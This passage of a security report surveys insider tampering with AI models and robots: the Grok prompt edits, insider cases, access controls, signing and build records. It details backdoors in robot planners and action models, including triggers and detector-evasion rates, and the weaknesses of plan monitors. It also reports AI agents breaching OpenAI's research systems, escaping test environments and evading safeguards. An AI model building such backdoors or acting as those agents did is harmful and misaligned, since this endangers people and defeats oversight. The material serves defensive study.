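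A senior executive may never touch the training code but has authority over the people who do. According to Banerjee and Aarne, executives may override security controls and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its engine software recognised official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. None of the three cases involved an AI model, though, so they are evidence of how leaders behave but don't show how easily one could plant a secret loyalty.

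Today an executive would probably need engineers to carry out such a plan, and any of them could refuse or report it. Banerjee expects executives to use an automated AI researcher, which would remove this obstacle.

AI agents can be insiders too. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the usual definition of an insider still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) adds that programmes for detecting insiders have not yet adapted to AI. Banerjee and Aarne worry that an agent helping to train its successor could tamper with the training to pass on its own goals, though they thought that the models of the time probably couldn't do this. In the summer of 2026, however, a group of OpenAI's agents combined several weaknesses to break into the company's research infrastructure,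 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

### Two edits to Grok's instructions

The clearest public examples of staff changing an AI product without approval come from xAI. Users could read the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and in February 2025 they noticed a new line instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company, believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

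xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved, and that the system was working as it should because the prompts were open to inspection. A former xAI engineer asked publicly whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review, according to VentureBeat.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). xAI admitted that someone had got around its existing review process for prompt changes, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

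The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told Arab News that someone had apparently written Grok's response into the system and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. If so, a more careful edit that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

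xAI gave the account of both incidents and did not name either employee. Outsiders can't check whether the May edit lacked approval. This matters because Grok's replies echoed views that Musk often expresses, although no public evidence shows that Musk or another executive ordered the edit. The commentator Renée DiResta proposed that companies disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour in response to a news story, a regulator or an executive's decision. Such a rule would at least force a company to state which changes it had authorised.

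Both edits were also unusually easy to find. In February users could read the new instruction, and in May the effects of the edit appeared in public replies across X. An insider who edited the model's weights would leave no instruction for users to read, and could use a backdoor to hide the effects.

### An intern at ByteDance and a recorder at OpenAI

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has confirmed that it dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern worked on an advertising technology team. Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* reports that ByteDance described the target as a research project.

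The company made its statement after rumours spread on Chinese social media. It said the interference had not affected its commercial operations or large language models, and denied that the damage exceeded $10 million, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*. This was sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's terms, because ByteDance described disruption rather than an attempt to make a model serve someone else. The case shows that a junior person at a company can get enough access to a training project to damage it.

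A more famous case involves no known tampering. On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. A prosecutor said in a hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. In an October filing, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had encouraged the engineer to join a Saudi AI project, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

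The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, and the complaint does not allege spying, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* notes, though news coverage often treated the case as espionage. In November, prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said many of the recorded discussions may have involved trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. The engineer denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia and has pleaded not guilty. A judge granted bail on 24 November, and the trial is due to start on 20 January.

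None of these accounts mentions any change to OpenAI's code, data or models. The same is true of the case against a former Google engineer, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The engineer stole thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. These cases are good evidence that AI companies face threats from their own staff, but weaker evidence about planted changes, because someone who can copy a document can't necessarily alter a model.

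### Access and security at OpenAI

The recording case drew attention to how much OpenAI's staff could see. In a Reuters investigation published in November 2026 and carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the company's practices said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, known as a monorepo. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and complicated, which may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

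OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the monorepo contains neither the model weights nor all of the company's code. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can restrict access to its most sensitive projects and still let staff read much about the rest.

The complaints about the monorepo concern what code staff could read, but another finding bears more directly on planted changes. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked the modifications for security problems. An insider who altered such a tool could perhaps make a bad test result look good. Reuters did not report that anyone had done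 this, and OpenAI said that it now regularly reviews its internal tools.

The New York Times had already reported, in a story republished by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, and they added no security measures. The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

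An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its story discloses. Its account is based partly on messages its reporters saw, which makes it stronger than anonymous recollection alone.

OpenAI now publicly names insiders among the attackers it defends against, along with criminals and foreign states. It says it uses AI tools to check code changes and search its systems for excessive permissions, according to Help Net Security. People still make the high-impact decisions. In August, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that on 3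 November OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint", in which researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems will test its defences. OpenAI's statements about its measures and plans don't show how well the measures would stop a skilled employee.

### Controls that limit a single person

Companies can arrange access so that one dishonest person can't do much alone. Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs, and programmes for detecting insiders. The table lists six common controls and the case each would most plausibly have hindered or helped to resolve.

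| Control | What it requires | Relevant case |
|---|---|---|
| Least access | People can open or change only what their current work needs | ByteDance, if the project lay outside the intern's own work |
| Approval by two people | A second person must agree before a change takes effect | Grok, February 2025 |
| Separation of duties | Whoever writes a change can't also approve it, release it or control the review system | Grok, May 2025 |
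| Compartments | Staff see only the projects to which the company has admitted them | The Google thefts, if the documents lay outside the engineer's projects |
| Logs the user can't alter | The system records every action where the person acting can't edit the record | Grok, May 2025, by showing who made the edit and who approved it |
| Protected reporting channels | Staff can report a concern to someone independent, without punishment | The warnings at OpenAI |

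Requiring two people to approve each change works best when software enforces the rule. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone bypassed it. If the servers had rejected any prompt that lacked a second person's digital approval, an employee would have needed an accomplice or a flaw in the servers to change the prompt. The same rule would hinder an outsider who had taken over one employee's account.

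If one employee in 1,000 would misuse their access, and the system picks two people at random to make and approve a change, the chance that both are dishonest is one in a million. But an insider who can choose the approver will choose a friend, or a busy colleague who approves everything. The approver also has to understand the change. Almost anyone could have seen that the February instruction to Grok was a bad idea, but reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiments missed most security flaws when nobody had asked them to look for any.

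Logs make a change riskier to attempt and easier to trace, though they don't prevent it. To return to a clean checkpoint, a developer has to know when the tampering began, and the log may be the only record of that. The insider has a strong reason to erase it, so a separate team should hold a copy that engineers can't reach. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* discusses a lawsuit in which xAI accuses a former engineer of taking confidential material, and mentions reports alleging that the engineer deleted logs.

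None of the six controls would reliably have prevented the alleged recording at OpenAI, because a microphone picks up whatever people say near it. Compartments might have hindered one part of the alleged preparation. According to the court filing that Reuters cites, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who believe the case shows a need for tighter controls on what employees can access. Such controls need to cover AI assistants too, because an assistant with wide access can find in seconds what an employee would otherwise have to search for.

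Executives are the hardest people to control in this way. A subordinate may not feel free to refuse them approval, and the head of security may report to the person who wants the exception. A company could require a second executive or a board member to approve any override, and send a record of it to someone the executive can't fire. The same applies to reporting channels. The two OpenAI employees took their concerns to executives who wanted the tests finished on time, so a channel that led to someone with no stake in the schedule might have served them better. Their warnings were about the monitoring of models, but an engineer who suspected a colleague of planting a change would face the same problem.

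### RAND's security levels

Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for judging how well a company protects its models, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Security*, describes Level 1 as a defence against amateurs and Level 5 as a defence for a company that is a state's priority target. Level 3 is the one that addresses insiders, along with organised criminals. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching it, designed so that a company can put them in place within six to 12 months.

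These levels concern the theft of weights, though, and RAND explicitly left the protection of a model's integrity out of the 2024 study. Some of its advice serves both purposes. In a newsletter, RAND recommends that companies set up insider-threat programmes, pay outsiders to simulate attacks and reduce the number of people who can access the weights, which also reduces the number who could tamper with them.

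Other defences against theft would do little against tampering. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes it easier to notice someone copying them out of the company. An insider who edits the weights doesn't have to take anything out, and the Lazarus attack altered only seven neurons in one layer. To prevent tampering, a company would have to restrict and record who can write to the files as strictly as who can copy them.

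### Speed and openness

Some people in the industry doubt that companies will accept the drawbacks of tighter controls. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense, according to the Reuters investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture, because it attracts staff and helps people combine ideas.

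By 2025 OpenAI was using "information tenting", under which only staff formally admitted to a project could access or discuss it. This frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. The article also reports concerns about xenophobia, since a large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent and fears of foreign espionage could turn into suspicion of them. Controls that apply to everyone with a given kind of access avoid some of this unfairness, because they don't depend on guessing who is disloyal.

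Security measures become much more demanding as the attacker gets stronger. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar five-level scale to research ideas, with compartments as the central principle. The third level adds controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare, so a company might reasonably accept the third level but reject the fifth.

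Poor security can slow research as well. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its models evaded new safeguards. The misbehaviour came from AI agents, not staff, but earlier investment in monitoring and isolation might have prevented some of the delays.

Much of this dispute is about who may read a company's research, but planting a change depends mainly on who may alter its systems. A company can let many people read its training code and still require a second approval for every edit. That would slow some work, and Anthropic already describes code review as a bottleneck. But it would interfere much less with the exchange of ideas than closed compartments. Wide reading access can also help expose tampering, as it did when users spotted the February edit to Grok's prompt. Data filters and unreleased tests are an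 exception, because an insider who has read them knows what a planted change has to get past.

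## What is different when the software controls a robot?

A backdoored coding agent does damage through files and commands, and a developer who finds the problem can often restore a clean version. A robot's software also drives motors, so a backdoor can injure someone, and restoring a clean version doesn't undo the injury. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, considers backdoors particularly dangerous in robots because they can have direct physical effects. But engineers can also limit what a robot can physically do by using parts that work without the software, which is impossible for a chatbot.

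### From the chip to the cloud

A robot runs many programs at once, often on several small computers. These are the main layers, from the bottom up:

| Layer | What it does | What someone who altered it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Starts the circuit boards and runs sensors and motor drives | Falsify a joint's position, and survive a reinstallation of everything above |
| Operating system | Runs the other programs and controls what each may access | Take over any program on that computer |
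| Motor control | Turns "step forward" into signals for each joint | Make the robot fall, or hit harder |
| Communication | Carries messages between the robot's parts | Forge sensor readings or commands |
| Planning model | Turns a request into a list of steps | Add a harmful step |
| Phone app | Lets the owner set up and steer the robot | Send commands in the owner's name |
| Cloud service | Connects robots and apps over the internet | Reach many robots at once |
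| Remote updates | Replace software in the other layers | Install any of these changes |

Someone who controls a low layer of a robot's software can often override the layers above it. For example, altered motor-control software can swing an arm too fast even if the planning model specified a gentle movement.

Several organisations may supply these layers, as in the robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company known for affordable robot dogs and humanoids. Unitree's *Go1 Edu* describes a robot dog that uses a microcontroller as its main control board, a Raspberry Pi (a cheap general-purpose computer) for movement and other boards for sensing. The G1, a humanoid, combines Chinese hardware with open-source communication software and Unitree's own control programs, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025). The firmware of all Unitree's models comes from one codebase,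 MIT Cheetah (NVD, *CVE-2025-35027*), so a single mistake can affect both dogs and humanoids. Owners can also add software from other suppliers. For example, Hugging Face's *Unitree G1* explains how to operate and train the humanoid with Hugging Face's software.

The company that sells a robot may be unable to inspect everything in it. A chip maker may deliver firmware without the source code. If the seller rents the planning model from another company, it can only send the model inputs and observe the outputs.

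### An undocumented service in a robot dog

In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service called CloudSail. The service normally started whenever the robot did, and it opened a connection that let someone reach the robot over the internet even if it was behind a firewall. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the public notice of the flaw, anyone with the right key could take complete control of the robot and use it to enter the owner's network.

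SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that, according to the service's data, 1,919 devices had connected to it at some point, but only two were still active. The researchers could view live camera images from active robots without logging in. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point. The small number of active robots limited the danger in 2025, but it doesn't show how many an intruder could have reached in earlier years.

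Unitree called the problem a vulnerability and denied that it was a backdoor. In a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said it had launched the service in October 2021 to demonstrate remote control to customers. It said another company, Zexi Cloud, provided and stored the key, and hackers had obtained it illegally. Unitree changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down five days later.

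Unitree argued that a backdoor requires concealment and intent. It said that customers could log in with the standard password and see the service's files, and that the terms of its remote-communication service mentioned the risks. The visible files suggest that nobody tried very hard to hide the service. But an owner who had never heard of it had no reason to look, and AHA! points out that Unitree didn't ask owners to opt in or out. Unitree also chose to put the service on its robots, although Zexi Cloud may have been responsible for the key.

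By the earlier definition for AI systems, the tunnel isn't a planted change from Unitree's point of view, because Unitree installed it. But for a university that built its own system on a Go1, the tunnel was a part its supplier hadn't disclosed.

### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an account of flaws in the education version of Unitree's G1 robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) explains that the flaws let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers, without a password. The attack combined errors in the robot's software with a missing check in Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to people who didn't own it.

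Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that a compromised G1 robot could attack the next one in range, though Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. Laflamme also warned that an attacker could replace the robot's image-recognition models with backdoored ones, or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). An accidental flaw can thus give an attacker the access needed to plant a deliberate change.

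INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the official record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Unitree added the missing cloud check before Laflamme published. On the day of publication, nobody had publicly confirmed a firmware version that fixed the rest, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026). On 1 September, Unitree released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

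### Intent or carelessness?

Someone deliberately installed the Go1's tunnel, but their reason is disputed. The G1's flaws look like programming errors, yet they gave an attacker at least as much control as the tunnel did. How much access a flaw gives is therefore poor evidence of whether it was deliberate.

Makris told Axios that the researchers couldn't say for certain whether Unitree had intended surveillance or whether the cause was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". They had found an unfinished payment page for the tunnel service, which would fit an abandoned product, but they also wondered whether the page was an excuse prepared in case someone discovered the tunnel. The chair of the US House committee on China nevertheless called the tunnel "intentional".

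Missing checks are also common enough that one could be an accident. Shark's robot vacuums had a similar problem until July 2026, when the company fixed permissions that let someone use a certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others. But an insider could leave out such a check on purpose. To tell whether it was deliberate, an investigator would need the company's messages, design documents and record of code changes, which outsiders rarely see.

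A company's response to a report doesn't show whether it left the flaw on purpose, either. After Makris and Finisterre reported another Bluetooth flaw, in four Unitree models, the company stopped answering them in July 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). A year later, Laflamme praised its security team. Unitree may have become better at handling reports, but a company that had left a flaw on purpose would also have good reason to respond politely and fix it once someone found it.

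Makris said of the two explanations, "Both answers are equally bad". That is roughly right for an owner deciding whether to disconnect a robot today. Which explanation is true matters more for the next update, because a careless company can improve its checks, while a company that wants secret access can add it again. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree partly because its robots are cheap and easy to buy. A long list of known Unitree flaws therefore doesn't show that other makers' robots are safer.

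### A planner that turns on a hand

Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State planted a backdoor themselves, which left no doubt about intent. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, which targeted the planning layer. The team presented the work at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

The planner in this study has two parts. A general language model runs on a central server, and each robot has a "soft prompt", a small set of learned numbers that adapts the model to a setting such as a kitchen. The attacker either supplies poisoned training data for the soft prompt or trains the soft prompt directly, and does not change the language model. Someone who verified the central model's weights would therefore find nothing wrong.

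When a request contained a trigger word, the planner was meant to write three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. The team tested seven language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and trained two triggers into each planner. With a trigger, the plans contained between 97.3% and 100% of the malicious steps. This measure gives partial credit for incomplete plans, but even at the lowest figure, at least 92% of plans included the cut. Without a trigger, the planners avoided the harmful steps in at least 99.4% of cases.

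Ordinary use would probably not have exposed the backdoor. The team ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator, using five of the models. The attacked planners succeeded in 45% to 71% of attempts on average, and each did slightly better than its clean version. But results for individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. One model's success rate at petting a cat fell from 74% to 37%, which a careful tester might have investigated.

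A planner could also learn many triggers. With 20 triggers, even the least reliable one produced 98.1% of the malicious steps, and other words accidentally set off the attack only 1.6% of the time. When the researchers took some triggers from earlier studies and chose the rest at random, accidental activation rose to 40.3%, which would have made the backdoor much easier to notice. In another test, one trigger produced the knife plan and a second produced a plan to put a cat on a stove.

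The team also demonstrated the attack on a robot arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a model hand on the table. When a request to serve an apple included the trigger word, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and moved to cut the hand. This shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but the demonstration didn't measure how often the attack would succeed. The success rates above are for written plans. The attacker also needs someone to include the trigger word in a request.

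### Checking the plan before the robot moves

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence built by the same group, uses a second, trusted language model to judge each plan. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks one action at a time and updates a record of where everything is. This is meant to catch harm spread over several steps that each look harmless. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do something else, and later serve coffee in the same cup.

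The researchers started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a list of 91. In the hardest cases, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the judge read the whole plan at once. Three of the judges did well at the simple check, and PROTEA made them worse:

| Judge | Malicious plans caught, simple check | With PROTEA | Correct alarms, simple check | With PROTEA |
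|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

These judges raised false alarms when they saw one action at a time, such as when the robot merely approached a bin or threw away clean towels. PROTEA did help three other models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of malicious plans with the simple check. The harm all the judges missed most often was the loss of important things, such as keys or a phone thrown in the rubbish.

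False alarms would be a serious problem at home. If half the test plans were malicious, Grok-3-mini's figures imply that it stopped about 7% of harmless plans with the simple check and 43% with PROTEA. Even at the lower rate, a robot that does 50 chores a day would be interrupted three or four times a day, and its owner might soon switch the checker off. The judges were small or older models, and newer ones would probably do better.

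Altaweel and colleagues tested PROTEA on their own collection of plans, not on plans from the backdoored planner. A plan that openly includes "cut hand" should be among the easier to catch. PROTEA also relies on the judge being clean and the robot doing what the plan describes, so it offers no protection against altered motor control.

### Robots that don't write plans

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints directly into movements, so a checker like PROTEA has no list of steps to read.

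*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes backdoors in such models that activate only when several conditions are met at once. In the most complex design, the robot must be in a certain physical state, a certain visual cue must be present, and the instruction must contain a certain word. A different word in the instruction suppresses the malicious behaviour even when both physical conditions are met. A tester who happened to recreate the scene could therefore see nothing unusual.

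The backdoors with this off-switch worked in 63–71% of attempts, and the models still completed all their normal tasks. The designs reduced the detection rate of a standard program for spotting unusual data from 96–98% to 1–18%. Other detectors might do better. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports running a simpler backdoor of this kind on physical robots as well as in simulation. An object in view and a phrase in the instruction together made the robot perform a long series of movements the attacker had chosen.

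### What still protects people if the software is compromised?

A separate safety controller can measure a robot's speed and force and cut the power when either exceeds a fixed limit. This works only if the robot's main computer can't change the limit. The G1's collision detection doesn't meet that condition, because an attacker with full control of the robot could turn it off.

Even a truly independent limit covers only harm that takes speed or force. If the limit is 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, that force spread over 50 square centimetres of padding exerts a pressure of 1 newton per square centimetre. The same force through a blade with an edge area of 0.1 square centimetres exerts 500 newtons per square centimetre. Some harm needs almost no force, such as putting detergent in a coffee maker or medicine in the bin, as plans in PROTEA's tests did. Ravichandran, Robey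 and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, likewise warn that traditional approaches to robot safety don't address the new weaknesses of language models.

Nvidia is reportedly working on chips that would interpret a humanoid robot's surroundings and stop the robot when conditions look unsafe, according to Popular Science. Such a chip might recognise dangers that a fixed limit misses. But it has to interpret sensor data, so it can make mistakes and could itself contain a planted change.

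A hard-wired stop button cuts power to the motors through a circuit that no program controls. A stop command sent over a network is much weaker. The Vision 60 is a robot dog that armed forces use. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could send it commands, including the emergency stop, and another flaw let an attacker lock out the real operator. INCIBE's advisory lists no fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

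Someone still has to notice the danger and reach the stop button. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second will have travelled a metre. Cutting the power can also cause an accident, since a walking robot may fall and an arm may drop what it holds. Neura Robotics, a German company, is reportedly designing humanoids that fold up when they can't keep their balance, which should be safer than toppling over. A stop button also doesn't help when a robot stands still and secretly films, because people nearby may see no reason to press it.

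Signing updates helps keep altered software off the robot in the first place, because the robot refuses any update without the maker's valid signature. Unitree's robots lacked this protection in February 2026, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). They accepted any correctly encrypted update, and the information needed to encrypt one was in the robot's own software. Someone with special access to a robot could install a backdoor that later updates wouldn't remove. AHA! knew of no public method for installing such an update without the owner's knowledge.

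A signature wouldn't have stopped UniBLEed, which exploited mistakes in Unitree's genuine firmware, or the Go1's tunnel, which Unitree installed itself. It also may not cover what reaches the robot by other routes. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) shows that altering data in the phone app was enough to take over a Go2 robot dog.

Running the robot without the cloud would have kept strangers on the internet out of the Go1. It would also have blocked the attack that researchers presented at a Chaos Computer Club event in December 2025, which used a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. But an attacker using UniBLEed only had to be within Bluetooth range, and a backdoored planning model works just as well on a computer inside the robot. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth too, but says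 "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

A robot that stays offline also misses remote updates, such as the one Unitree used to fix the Go2's phone-app flaw. Fixes are already scarce. Of 255 robot flaws in a database that a group of hackers launched in December 2026, only half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. An owner could copy updates to an offline robot by hand, but would then depend even more on the robot's ability to recognise a genuine update.

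## What can signatures, component lists and build records prove?

Anyone who installs an update on a robot or loads a model onto a server has to trust a file that someone else made. Five kinds of record can support that trust, and each proves something different.

| Record | Question it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Has the file changed since someone recorded its hash? | Whether the file was clean at that point |
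| Signature | Who approved it? | Whether they knew what was in it |
| Attestation | How, where and from what did someone build it? | Whether an attacker had taken over the build |
| Component list | What is inside? | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
| Public log | Has anyone altered the record later? | Whether the record was true to begin with |

### One model file, from training to deployment

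Suppose a developer has just trained a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the file is 2 terabytes. An engineer calculates its hash, a checksum designed to detect deliberate tampering. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. When the model reaches the data centre a week later, another engineer calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, nothing in the file has changed.

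An intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash stored next to it. The release manager therefore signs the hash with a secret key, and the servers reject any model without a valid signature. The intruder can calculate the hash of a tampered model but can't sign it without the key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this exact file, but not that the release manager examined the file or that nobody else had the key.

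If the intruder swapped the model before the release manager signed it, the signature would be valid for the wrong model. An attestation, which is a signed record that the training system creates automatically, helps detect such a swap. It lists the program, settings, data and starting weights the system used, and the hash of the file it produced. A model that the intruder trained elsewhere would have no such record.

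A component list names the datasets, software and earlier models used to build a product. If researchers later find a backdoor in one of them, the developer can look up which of its products are affected.

Finally, the developer enters the signature in a public log. The log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single hash. If someone changes or deletes an old entry, the log no longer matches the combined hash that other people saved earlier. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that it contains a particular entry. The log doesn't contain the model, so the weights stay secret. The log also helps if someone steals the signing key. When servers accept only models whose signatures are in the log, the thief has to enter the forged signature publicly, where the developer can notice it.

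Now suppose a contractor had added poisoned examples to the post-training data two months earlier. The hash matches and the signature is genuine. The attestation correctly names the program and the dataset, the component list includes the dataset, and nobody has altered the log. The model passes all five checks despite having a backdoor, because the poisoned examples entered through the process the developer had approved.

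### Signing a model

OpenSSF Model Signing is a free tool for signing models of any format and size and checking the signatures. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its first full version in April 2025, with project leads from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. OpenSSF, the open-source security group behind the tool, considers signing especially important because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it.

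Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and lists each file with its hash in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest. An attacker who edited the chat template but not the weights would therefore still cause a hash mismatch.

Sigstore is a free service that confirms who is signing a model, and its *Security model* describes Rekor, its public log of signatures. Developers can instead sign with their own keys or certificates. To check a model, a user enters the identity they expect to find on the signature, as the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. This matters because an attacker can sign a tampered model with a valid identity of their own.

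There is little evidence that companies use the tool. When OpenSSF published the full specification in June 2025, Maruseac (2025) thanked contributors at Meta, IBM, Microsoft and several other companies, but a company can help write a tool without using it to sign its own models. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labelled "alpha", a term for early software.

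### Build records and their limits

SLSA, the standard for build records that came up in the TanStack case, has four levels, which SLSA's *Build* defines.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how someone built the package | Against honest mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
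| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Against tampering during the build |

Level 2 may also deter insiders, because getting around it takes a deliberate act that could cost them their job.

Several reports described the attestations on TanStack's malicious packages as SLSA Level 3. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind the SLSA standard, rejects this because npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2 and the build service didn't provide the isolation that Level 3 requires. The attacker had to plant files in a cache that another job used and reach the signing credentials from code inside a build, and Level 3 isolation prevents both.

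The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument is convincing for this attack. Level 3 would not have fixed the job that ran strangers' code, and the project accepts that isolation can't show whether the source code or build instructions are trustworthy.

Stricter checks of the attestations would not have helped, because the attestations named the right repository, release job and build service. A better warning sign was that new packages appeared during release jobs that failed. SLSA points out that an alert for this combination could have revealed the attack within minutes.

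The current version of the standard, 1.2, has a separate set of levels for source code. These record who was involved in a change and whether it met the project's review rules, so an attacker has to get past the reviewers as well as the build service. According to SLSA, another set of levels, for the build environment, is meant to detect tampering with the build machines.

Each improvement changes what customers have to trust. On GitHub, for example, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared set of build instructions instead of writing their own. Customers then have to trust whoever controls the shared instructions rather than every developer.

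### Component lists for AI

A software component list is usually called a software bill of materials, or SBOM. An SBOM would not have revealed the backdoor in XZ Utils, because it would have correctly listed a release that everybody thought was safe. Once Freund published the warning, though, a company with complete SBOMs could have found every affected product in minutes.

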